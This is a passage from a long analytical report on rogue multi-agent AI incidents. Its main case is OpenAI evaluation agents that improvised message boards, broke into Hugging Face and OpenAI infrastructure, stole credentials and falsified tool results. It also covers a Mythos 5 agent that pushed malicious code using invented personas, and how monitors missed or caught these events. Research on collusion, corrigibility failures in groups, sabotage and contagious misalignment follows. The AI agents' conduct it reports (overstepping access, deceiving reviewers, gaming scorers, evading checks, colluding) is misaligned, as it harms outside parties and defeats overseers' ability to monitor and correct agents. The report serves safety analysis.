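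Neither cause explains why stuck agents turned to one another. OpenAI points to how it trains its models to collaborate. They learn to split a job among several agents, which exchange information through an official tool. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised their own way to communicate even though the tool was switched off, and the training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

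The same training may explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers. A researcher suggested this to Wijk and colleagues, who did not investigate it because it was outside their scope. OpenAI says it believes the official tool and the improvised channels are linked. A firmer answer would require comparing the model with a similar one that had never trained with the tool.

Lemieux and Abouzeid connect these events to a 1938 theory by the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that people under pressure to reach a goal tend to "innovate" by finding their own means when the legitimate ones are blocked. The theory fits the OpenAI agents well and requires no assumptions about machine psychology. But Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that they could study only incidents that companies and institutes had disclosed, and an agent that stops when it meets an obstacle does not cause an incident.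 A full test of the theory would also have to include the agents that had an unsolvable task and never used the board.

### The institute's own incident

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing also made contact with one another, on a much smaller scale. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was running seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to reach a protected piece of data. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had to escape from a sandbox to get online. In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that the institute had not authorised, some directed at real people and organisations.

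Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

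One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents in other runs that were working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and followed. This is closer to the notes that OpenAI's agents left in May than to the organised projects of July, and Anderson considers it less egregious than the OpenAI case.

Even this much contact makes the institute's numbers harder to interpret. An agent that picks up an account prepared by an earlier one can misbehave more easily, so the ten runs are not independent cases. The institute also says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore a weak basis for predicting how often Mythos 5 would act this way elsewhere.

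It can also be hard to tell how many agents are involved. According to the institute's technical report, the account that vouched for the malicious code was a second account that one agent had created to pose as another human. Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about language models, quotes this passage but describes the account as a second agent. Counting accounts would have given too many agents in this case, and too few when later agents reused an account.

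The institute's explanation overlaps with OpenAI's. The task was hard, the agents were persistent, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI also found the behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. An apparently impossible task may therefore make this behaviour more likely, but it isn't necessary.

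The case could also help test OpenAI's explanation about training, because Mythos 5 comes from a different company. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work with subagents in a similar way, but he has no confirmation. If Anthropic does not, agents can pick up the habit of contacting one another in some other way.

### No sign of a hidden plan

Neither case provides evidence for two more alarming explanations: that the agents were pursuing a hidden long-term goal of their own, and that they divided the work so that no monitor would see enough of it to raise an alarm.

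In the OpenAI case, the agents wrote mostly about passing the test and helping others to pass it. Anderson, who expects groups of agents to drift towards more ambitious goals, concedes that this group kept to an unambitious one. The agents' stated reasons for dividing the work were also ordinary. The coordinator wanted to avoid duplication, and the recruiters wanted volunteers with little left to lose. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote about misleading the scorer and getting past automated security checks that blocked them. The agents rarely wrote about avoiding detection by humans, and the examples were weak. The investigators caution that their searches could have missed stronger examples. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

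The institute's case contains more deliberate deception of people. When someone publicly identified the code as malicious, the Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, it also timed a comment from its second account so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This is the closest either case comes to disguised joint action, but a single agent did it, and it was trying to fool the maintainer, who was deciding whether to accept the code.

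The institute later investigated why that agent attacked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

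When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the person was simulated. They found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking that the person was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. Their evidence comes largely from the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not accurately reflect how it reached its conclusions. The evidence also comes from agents working alone, so it helps explain why Mythos 5 attacked but not why some agents left instructions for others.

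Agents that divide up a project merely to save effort may still get past separate checks. But the lack of a plan to evade monitors limits what these incidents can teach us about distributed attacks. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, the message board and one another. Agents trying to escape a monitor would have good reason to leave all of that out, and would probably be harder to catch.

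## What detected the OpenAI agents and what missed them

OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI has not described any alerts from the days when they were attacking Hugging Face. Its staff and security tools had noticed related activity several times before the attack, and another alert came six days after it ended. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did.

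### Warnings before the attack

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw that agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI does not explain how the team found this out or what it did next.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a cybersecurity tool detected a port sweep inside OpenAI's research network, meaning that something was probing for machines that would accept a connection. Staff investigated and correctly concluded that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using the internal package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

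OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A port sweep may have seemed unremarkable during a test of hacking ability, but the agents had already gone well beyond the test. They had gained administrator access to the package service the evening before, and by 29 June they could run their own programs on it.

The agents overloaded the service, which stopped working late on 4 July. A monitoring system raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found clear signs of a break-in on the service itself, including an unauthorised user account. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had rebuilt it, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

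The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But the staff who investigated the port sweep had identified the board eight days earlier, and the team in May had seen an agent use a message board about a month before that.

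OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. It had repaired the service but had done nothing about the agents' tendency to look for one another. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, an agent reached the internet again.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents launched in July set up new boards after OpenAI had erased the old one. The June investigation was more valuable for revealing that supposedly isolated agents were already communicating and breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure, which OpenAI could have considered before restarting the evaluations.

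OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead. OpenAI does not claim in either document that an earlier response would have stopped the attack, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did.

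### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days after locking the agents out, when it still didn't know whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI systems with much of the work of detecting and analysing the attack.

According to IT Brief Australia, Hugging Face used language models to separate significant signals from routine activity in its security software's records, and discovered the break-in by correlating those signals. It had no access to the agents' transcripts, so it relied on the traces they left on its machines. This was the closest the incident came to a joint check, although it combined events on computers rather than the records of known agents. Hugging Face's success shows that combining signals can work without access to the attackers' reasoning. Nobody has published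 a comparison with separate checks, so it isn't known whether they would have missed the break-in.

Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked analysis of malicious software, so it turned to GLM, a family of Chinese models. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the OpenAI transcripts, until OpenAI gave them access without the hacking filters. Companies may need to arrange such access before an emergency.

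OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, regards this as one of the main findings of OpenAI's report and calls the company's monitoring inadequate.

OpenAI found the answer through an alert about a different break-in. By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC that day, the cybersecurity tool reported unusual requests connected with the package service's access rights. Nothing in the alert indicated that Hugging Face was involved. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

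In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the same tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an agent that has access to its monitor may eventually be able to switch it off.

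On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. By comparing their findings, the companies established that they were probably investigating the same incident.

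OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work using the research model and closely related models, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Three kinds of failure

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one require different remedies. In some cases no monitor was running, in others a monitor covered only part of the activity, and in others people had the important facts but did not act on them.

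The clearest case of missing monitoring was in the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI did not have AI models monitoring the chain of thought there, though it already did in many of its large training runs and in most of its own staff's use of coding agents. Anderson describes OpenAI as deliberately switching off its monitoring. That fits the filters that block hacking better than it fits chain-of-thought monitoring, because a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts staff need not affect an agent's score. OpenAI says it had concentrated this kind of monitoring on coding rather than research work, which sounds more like a gap in coverage than a requirement of the test.

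It is less clear whether a monitor was running in May, when the agents first used a message board. The agents were in training then, and OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many training runs but does not say whether it monitored these. If it did, the monitors either missed the board or raised an alarm that had no effect. Knowing what happened would help show how well chain-of-thought monitoring works, because the evidence would come from the monitors OpenAI had at the time rather than from improved ones.

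Several monitors captured only part of what was happening. The cybersecurity tool could report unusual network activity, but someone then had to find out which agents were responsible and what they were trying to do. After the July outage, the responders saw a damaged service and repaired it. The 19 July alert concerned access rights at OpenAI and contained no sign that other agents had attacked another company a week earlier. A narrow tool like this can still be valuable because it may detect an agent whose reasoning looks harmless, but it needs to be connected to records that explain the agent's behaviour.

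The advice of 27 June is the clearest example of a failure to act. The tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated it found the message board and the way into the network, but the evaluation continued. The staff already had a correct explanation, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped. They needed a rule for how to respond to what they had found, or someone who understood its importance and had the authority to stop the run.

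After the outage, OpenAI acted quickly on the damage to its service but not on the communication between the agents that had caused the damage. That would have been reasonable after an ordinary computer break-in, where blocking the intruder's route and cancelling the stolen credentials may be enough. But OpenAI was about to launch thousands of new agents that might look for another route.

OpenAI's main problem before the attack was that important information did not lead to a decision, and its main problem during the attack was that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring fixes only the second.

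### Would OpenAI's current monitors have caught the agents?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This timing is plausible because the monitor would have had many chances to raise an alarm. The agents first obtained internal Hugging Face data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the monitor would have had to page someone before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had had internet access for more than two days and had been using message boards for about a day and a half. They had also taken over a customer's program running on the servers of Modal, a cloud computing company.

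However, OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied. For its reviews of past transcripts, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not make clear how much the monitor it now uses benefits from the same improvements. If it does benefit, success in the test would show that the monitor can recognise a repeat of the incident, but not how well it would recognise an attack that looks different.

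OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. The rate matters a lot in ExploitGym, where even an agent that follows the rules spends its time trying to break into software. With 20,000 agents, a rate of 1% would have meant nearly 200 false alarms along with the real ones. The result would be much more impressive if the monitor paged the team only a few times, mostly about agents that were really breaking the rules.

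Finally, staff might not have acted on the page. They let the run continue after an alert on 27 June, and on 19 July they took several hours to stop the runs. OpenAI has since introduced stricter rules on when staff must pause a run. Whether a page on 9 July would have stopped the attack depends on whether those rules had also been in force.

OpenAI also tested "auto-review", a system it offers to customers who use its coding agent, Codex. Before Codex takes an action that needs special permission, another AI model reviews the action and can block it or ask the user to confirm. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It does not give the number of runs, the exact share of actions flagged or the rate of false alarms.

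If the reviewer only has to raise an alarm, flagging most of the dangerous actions is more than enough, because a single flag could lead someone to stop the run. That success rate is less reassuring if the reviewer has to block every attempt. Suppose it blocks nine in ten attempts at a certain step, and ten agents each try once. If its mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one agent succeeds. That agent could then post the result on a message board for hundreds of others.

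A test on old records also cannot show how an agent would have reacted when the reviewer blocked it. These agents were unusually persistent, and Wijk and colleagues found that they often wrote about getting around automatic checks. Some might have given up and others found an action the reviewer would accept. OpenAI would have to run new agents with the reviewer switched on to find out.

OpenAI says that the filters in its public products would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. This third claim provides even less evidence, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, and those that follow its instructions also produce such answers. A filter that flags almost every agent does little to distinguish an agent attacking Hugging Face from one doing its assigned task. The filters might have prevented the incident by making the whole test impossible, but that would have defeated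 the test's purpose.

Nobody outside the company has checked these results. OpenAI and the independent investigators agreed that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigation's scope, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their work still offers some evidence about how well AI models read these transcripts, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for them.

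The model found plenty of open discussion of cheating, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second instance review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because the agents who approved the change were part of the conspiracy.

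These failures don't refute OpenAI's claim, because the investigators used a general-purpose model to answer many complicated questions, whereas a dedicated monitor may only need to detect that an agent is breaking the rules. But the failures are a good reason to ask for the monitor's actual verdicts instead of assuming that it will correctly interpret anything an agent states openly.

It is also unclear whether the monitors saw accurate records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, or about 7%. The cases they found were small, obvious tests. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither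 account includes enough information to confirm this.

In this incident, the chain of thought may have been more reliable than the record of what the agents did. The investigators found that the agents were keen to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning, and the investigators don't know why. If the agents didn't expect anyone to check their reasoning, they might have written less openly had they known about a monitor. The test of the chain-of-thought monitor, like the auto-review test, can't show how the agents would have behaved with the monitor present.

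### What separate checks could have caught

The incident is weak evidence for the institute's finding, because no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the attack. A monitor that checked the agents one at a time might well have detected the attack. Many agents used stolen credentials or wrote that they were going beyond their task, and either would be suspicious in a single transcript.

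The number of attackers would also have made detection easier. About 700 agents took part, so even with a 1% chance of catching each one, the monitor would almost certainly have caught at least one, unless it made the same mistake about all of them. In this respect the case is more like Mohsin and Rahman's committees, where one high score was usually enough, than like an attack in which every agent's part looks harmless.

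Reading the records together might still have changed how people responded. The team that saw one agent using a message board in May could easily have thought it a curiosity. A count of all the agents on the board and a summary of what they were sharing might have made the danger more obvious. But the staff who investigated the port sweep in June already knew that agents were communicating and using the package service to get into the network, and they still advised that the run could continue.

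## Why safe individual agents can form an unsafe group

Many of the OpenAI agents did things that would look suspicious in a single transcript, but a group can also cause harm when every member would pass a safety test by itself. Suppose two self-driving cars meet an ambulance on a narrow road. One has learned the American rule and pulls over to the right, the other has learned the Indian rule and pulls over to the left, and the ambulance can't get through. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with two language models, each trained on a different country's rule. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

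Either model would be safe on roads where everyone follows the rule it learned. A safety property **composes** if a group is sure to have it whenever every member does. Anderson argues that many properties don't compose. A group may lack something all its members have, such as a willingness to accept correction, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which individual models produced code with deliberate security flaws less than 3% of the time, but a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few safeguards together produced such code 43% of the time. The GTG-1002 hackers exploited the same gap between individual and group safety when they divided their espionage campaign among instances of Claude.

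Some properties of individual agents carry over to the group. For example, if none of ten agents has access to a database, the ten together have none either. Properties may not carry over if they depend on how much of a project an agent knows about or on what the other agents do.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. **Miscoordination** means agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the two cars. **Conflict** means agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for one without being worse for any other. **Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want, for example between sellers who should be competing. The OpenAI agents' message boards also count as collusion, because OpenAI meant those agents to work alone.

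Miscoordination should become rarer as models get better at communicating. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are part of the problem and more capable agents may produce worse results.

How the harm comes about also matters, because a monitor has to work from records. Agents may deliberately act together, they may cause harm that none of them intended, or many copies of one model may independently make the same mistake.

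| How the harm arises | Example | What a monitor would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate collusion | Sellers agree on a minimum price | The messages between them or, if there are none, all their prices and costs |
| Harm without intent | A team loses sight of a safety requirement when it divides up a project | The original instructions, each agent's share of the work and the finished product |
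| The same mistake by many copies | Thousands of instances flood a service with requests | How many instances made the same choice, and when |

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is **corrigible** if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when they are put together. It builds on a mathematical model from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which a single agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent isn't sure whether its action would help or harm, but the human knows and will usually block a harmful action, so waiting has an advantage.

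The human sometimes makes mistakes, however, so an agent that is confident enough acts at once. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent waits as long as μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, these limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

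In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 to the firm and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, either agent would wait for approval if the other had scrapped its own campaign. The table shows the values agent 1 expects.

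| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Waiting is agent 1's best choice only if agent 2 scraps its campaign. If agent 2 launches or waits, agent 1 does better by launching, because a manager who makes mistakes might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. For a similar reason, agent 2 does better by launching if agent 1 launches, since it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Both agents therefore launch, and neither asks the manager.

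By the paper's formula, a joint launch is a stable outcome, though not always the only one, whenever each agent values its own campaign at between about 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's at minus the same amount. A joint launch can therefore be stable for values other than those in the example, where waiting and launching differ by only 0.01.

If the values of the agents' actions simply add up, agents that are corrigible individually are also corrigible as a group, however many there are. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because small departures from additivity can break it. For example, if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 will act as if it were worth 0.55 and stop waiting. This failure also requires a fallible manager, because if the manager always chose the best option, waiting would never be worse than launching.

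The model has only two agents, which choose at the same time, can't communicate and answer to the same person. Communication could help them agree to wait, or agree not to. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), found that designers can make agents in a group accept correction in particular cases by giving them suitable uncertainty about the game they are in. None of this measures how often real language models would behave like the two advertising agents, but the model does show that testing each agent alone can miss the problem, because the developer would see it wait for approval. Once the agents were at work, even a per-instance monitor could notice an unapproved launch.

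### Teams that propose what one agent would not

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent on 12 tasks. In ten of them, the agents formed a consultancy, with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed one another to write a proposal for a client. Each client's request was based on a case in which American regulators had accused a real company of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had achieved by discriminating among borrowers.

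The other two tasks were software projects. One team built a system to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories attracted more views. The other team wrote a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant following the constitution Anthropic publishes as a standard for Claude's behaviour. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on this measure, on a scale from 1 to 7. They refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap. Because an AI model did the scoring, Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 proposals without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents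 0.72. The AI grader's scores were further apart, at 0.42 and 0.85.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, when a manager divided up a task, agents tended to consider only what their instructions mentioned, and the instructions left out ethics. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those making financial projections or searching the web did their tasks without raising any. Second, the other agents often ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing whoever had raised them. Reviewers in the software teams also did little to prevent unsafe results. One approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

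To see how a team came to disregard ethical concerns, a monitor would have to follow an objection from one transcript to the next and notice that no agent answered it. Detecting the harm could be much easier. The graders scored only the finished proposals, so a monitor that carefully read the transcript of the agent writing the proposal might have caught many of the same problems. These cases show that a safe model can produce an unsafe team, but not that monitoring each agent separately would miss the harmful proposal.

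The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because the newer model made single agents and teams equally more careful. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models, although one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Better training of individual agents can therefore make teams safer too, but a developer has to test the team to know whether it has.

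### Fixing prices without a conversation

The agents in those teams did not set out to do harm, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that deliberately cooperated against the interests of others. In a pricing game, three to eight agents acted as sellers, all paying the same wholesale price and each aiming to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

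When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. A monitor with access to that channel would need only a message or two to detect the collusion.

Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Economists call this tacit collusion. It leaves no agreement for a monitor to find, and each seller's transcript may show only a business tracking its competitors' prices. Equal prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because honest competitors with the same costs also tend to charge the same. The margin above cost would be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't report it for this version of the game.

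Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption increased margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The researchers could detect the likely collusion because they had retail and wholesale prices for many stations. These algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, so sellers can arrive at higher prices without language or a plan.

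### Thirty agents, one name

Copies of one model often make the same choice in situations where people usually make different ones. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

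The same habit can overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Repeating a request is reasonable for one agent, but the harm came from all of them doing it at once.

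Similar agents are more likely to fail at the same time, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of an agent, and each has a 1% chance of deleting an important file on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, the company will lose about ten files a day and almost never more than 25. If all the instances react to the same trigger in the same way, it will lose nothing on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 files on the remaining day. Staff who are ready to restore ten files a day may not be ready to restore 1,000 at once. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes.

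Anderson applies this to misaligned behaviour. Many agents at an AI company may work in the same codebase, so if something in it leads one instance to misbehave, the others are likely to misbehave too. Such a "sudden turn" requires neither a conspiracy nor a goal that the agents pursue everywhere. He thinks that AI companies underestimate this risk. He recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, since monitors can share errors too.

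A monitor that checks one agent at a time may detect the mistake in every transcript and still rate it too minor to report. Counting how many agents made it would show the scale, but the agents' similarity also makes group-level monitoring harder, because matching choices can be mistaken for coordination. If two of Anthropic's 30 agents are picked at random, there is a 35% chance that both used the name "mvp-game-loop". That match would look like proof of coordination to someone who expects agents' choices to vary as much as people's. Group-level monitoring therefore needs a baseline for how often copies of the same model match without coordinating.

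Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. This variety should help in an open market, but it will help less inside a company that runs thousands of copies of one model with similar instructions.

### Incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic told three instances of one model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. At first, none of them had any information about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model.

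With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and started sabotaging one another. They disabled accounts, shut down competing programs and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the others or the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed on how to resolve the dispute. Often they also apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

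The 98% describes only how the runs ended, and some Mythos 5 agents won by force before reversing what they had done. A truce may also leave a user without what they asked for. In several episodes, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing language, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust.

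A monitor could detect the sabotage from a single transcript, but it would have to compare the three agents' instructions to find the cause, because each set was reasonable on its own. Halting the most aggressive agent would leave the other two in the same conflict.

### Agents are often poor partners

Many agents can't work together well enough to carry out an attack that requires close teamwork. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, and all of the games were bad. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high rate of accepted changes while its agents truly shared files.

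Agents also fail to use what their partners know. In one test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts given to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had other facts that pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%.

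These failures are some protection against conspiracies, but the results for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 suggest that this protection won't last. Reluctance to communicate probably won't be much of an obstacle either. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that agents communicated without being told to in tests where groups of five had a message board. Poor teamwork does not protect against unintended harm. In the consultancy, things went wrong partly because agents ignored one another's warnings.

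### How easily bad ideas spread

Bad behaviour might also pass from agent to agent. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Mind Viruses* (2026) by planting ideas designed to spread. They told one agent in a team of six coding agents to convert the others to an ideology. The ideologies ranged from whale welfare to AI supremacy over humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. The idea of AI supremacy caught on among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those based on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models.

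Papadopoulos and colleagues also had agents meet in pairs, then wiped their memory of the conversation so that an idea could survive only in their files. If an agent passes on an idea with probability p at each meeting, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others. Agents that had written the idea into their permanent instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough. These ideas included an action for the agent to perform, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

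A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even after the researchers tried to develop ideas that would overcome it. Some of the warned agents persuaded the other agent to delete the idea. Agents with work to do were also less likely to pass ideas on, mostly because the work distracted them. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

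*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that misalignment can spread through interaction alone, without specially crafted messages, and that small shifts could build up among hundreds or thousands of agents. A warning about self-spreading ideas might do little against such gradual change.

Anderson suggests that the results of Papadopoulos and colleagues may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would take hold among agents. The planted ideas had nothing to do with the agents' work, so a busy agent had good reason to ignore them. On OpenAI's message boards, agents passed on ways to cheat at the task other agents were trying to complete. Focusing on a task could make an agent more receptive to advice on how to cheat at it, even if that focus distracts the agent from unrelated ideas such as the welfare of whales.

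## Linking and reading the records of many agents

A monitor has to compare transcripts to notice an unanswered objection or three incompatible sets of instructions. Comparing them is one of several steps. Someone must establish which instance produced each record, collect what the instances did and sent, put the events in order, and decide which records belong together. The monitor then has to shorten the records, judge them as a whole, and pass the serious cases to a person. An error at one step carries over to the next.

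The most detailed public example is the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who had to do all this to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. They knew that an attack had happened and where the agents had left most of their messages. A live monitor would have had to discover both. But much of the investigators' trouble came from records that nobody had designed for the purpose, and a company that plans to monitor groups can decide in advance what to record.

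### Telling the agents apart

The software that launches an agent can give it a unique identifier, but on OpenAI's main message board the agents went by names they had chosen. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a large project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. They were also unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent until they had enough transcripts to trace the messages to their writers. The names were usually consistent, apart from some cases of mistaken identity.

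The agents tried to fix this themselves by signing their messages, but they started too late for it to help much. The investigators found 19 names with a published key, and all 19 keys first appeared on 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the agents out. A signature also proves only that the sender holds a certain key. It would be better for a company's own software to attach an identifier to every action and message, where the agents cannot edit it.

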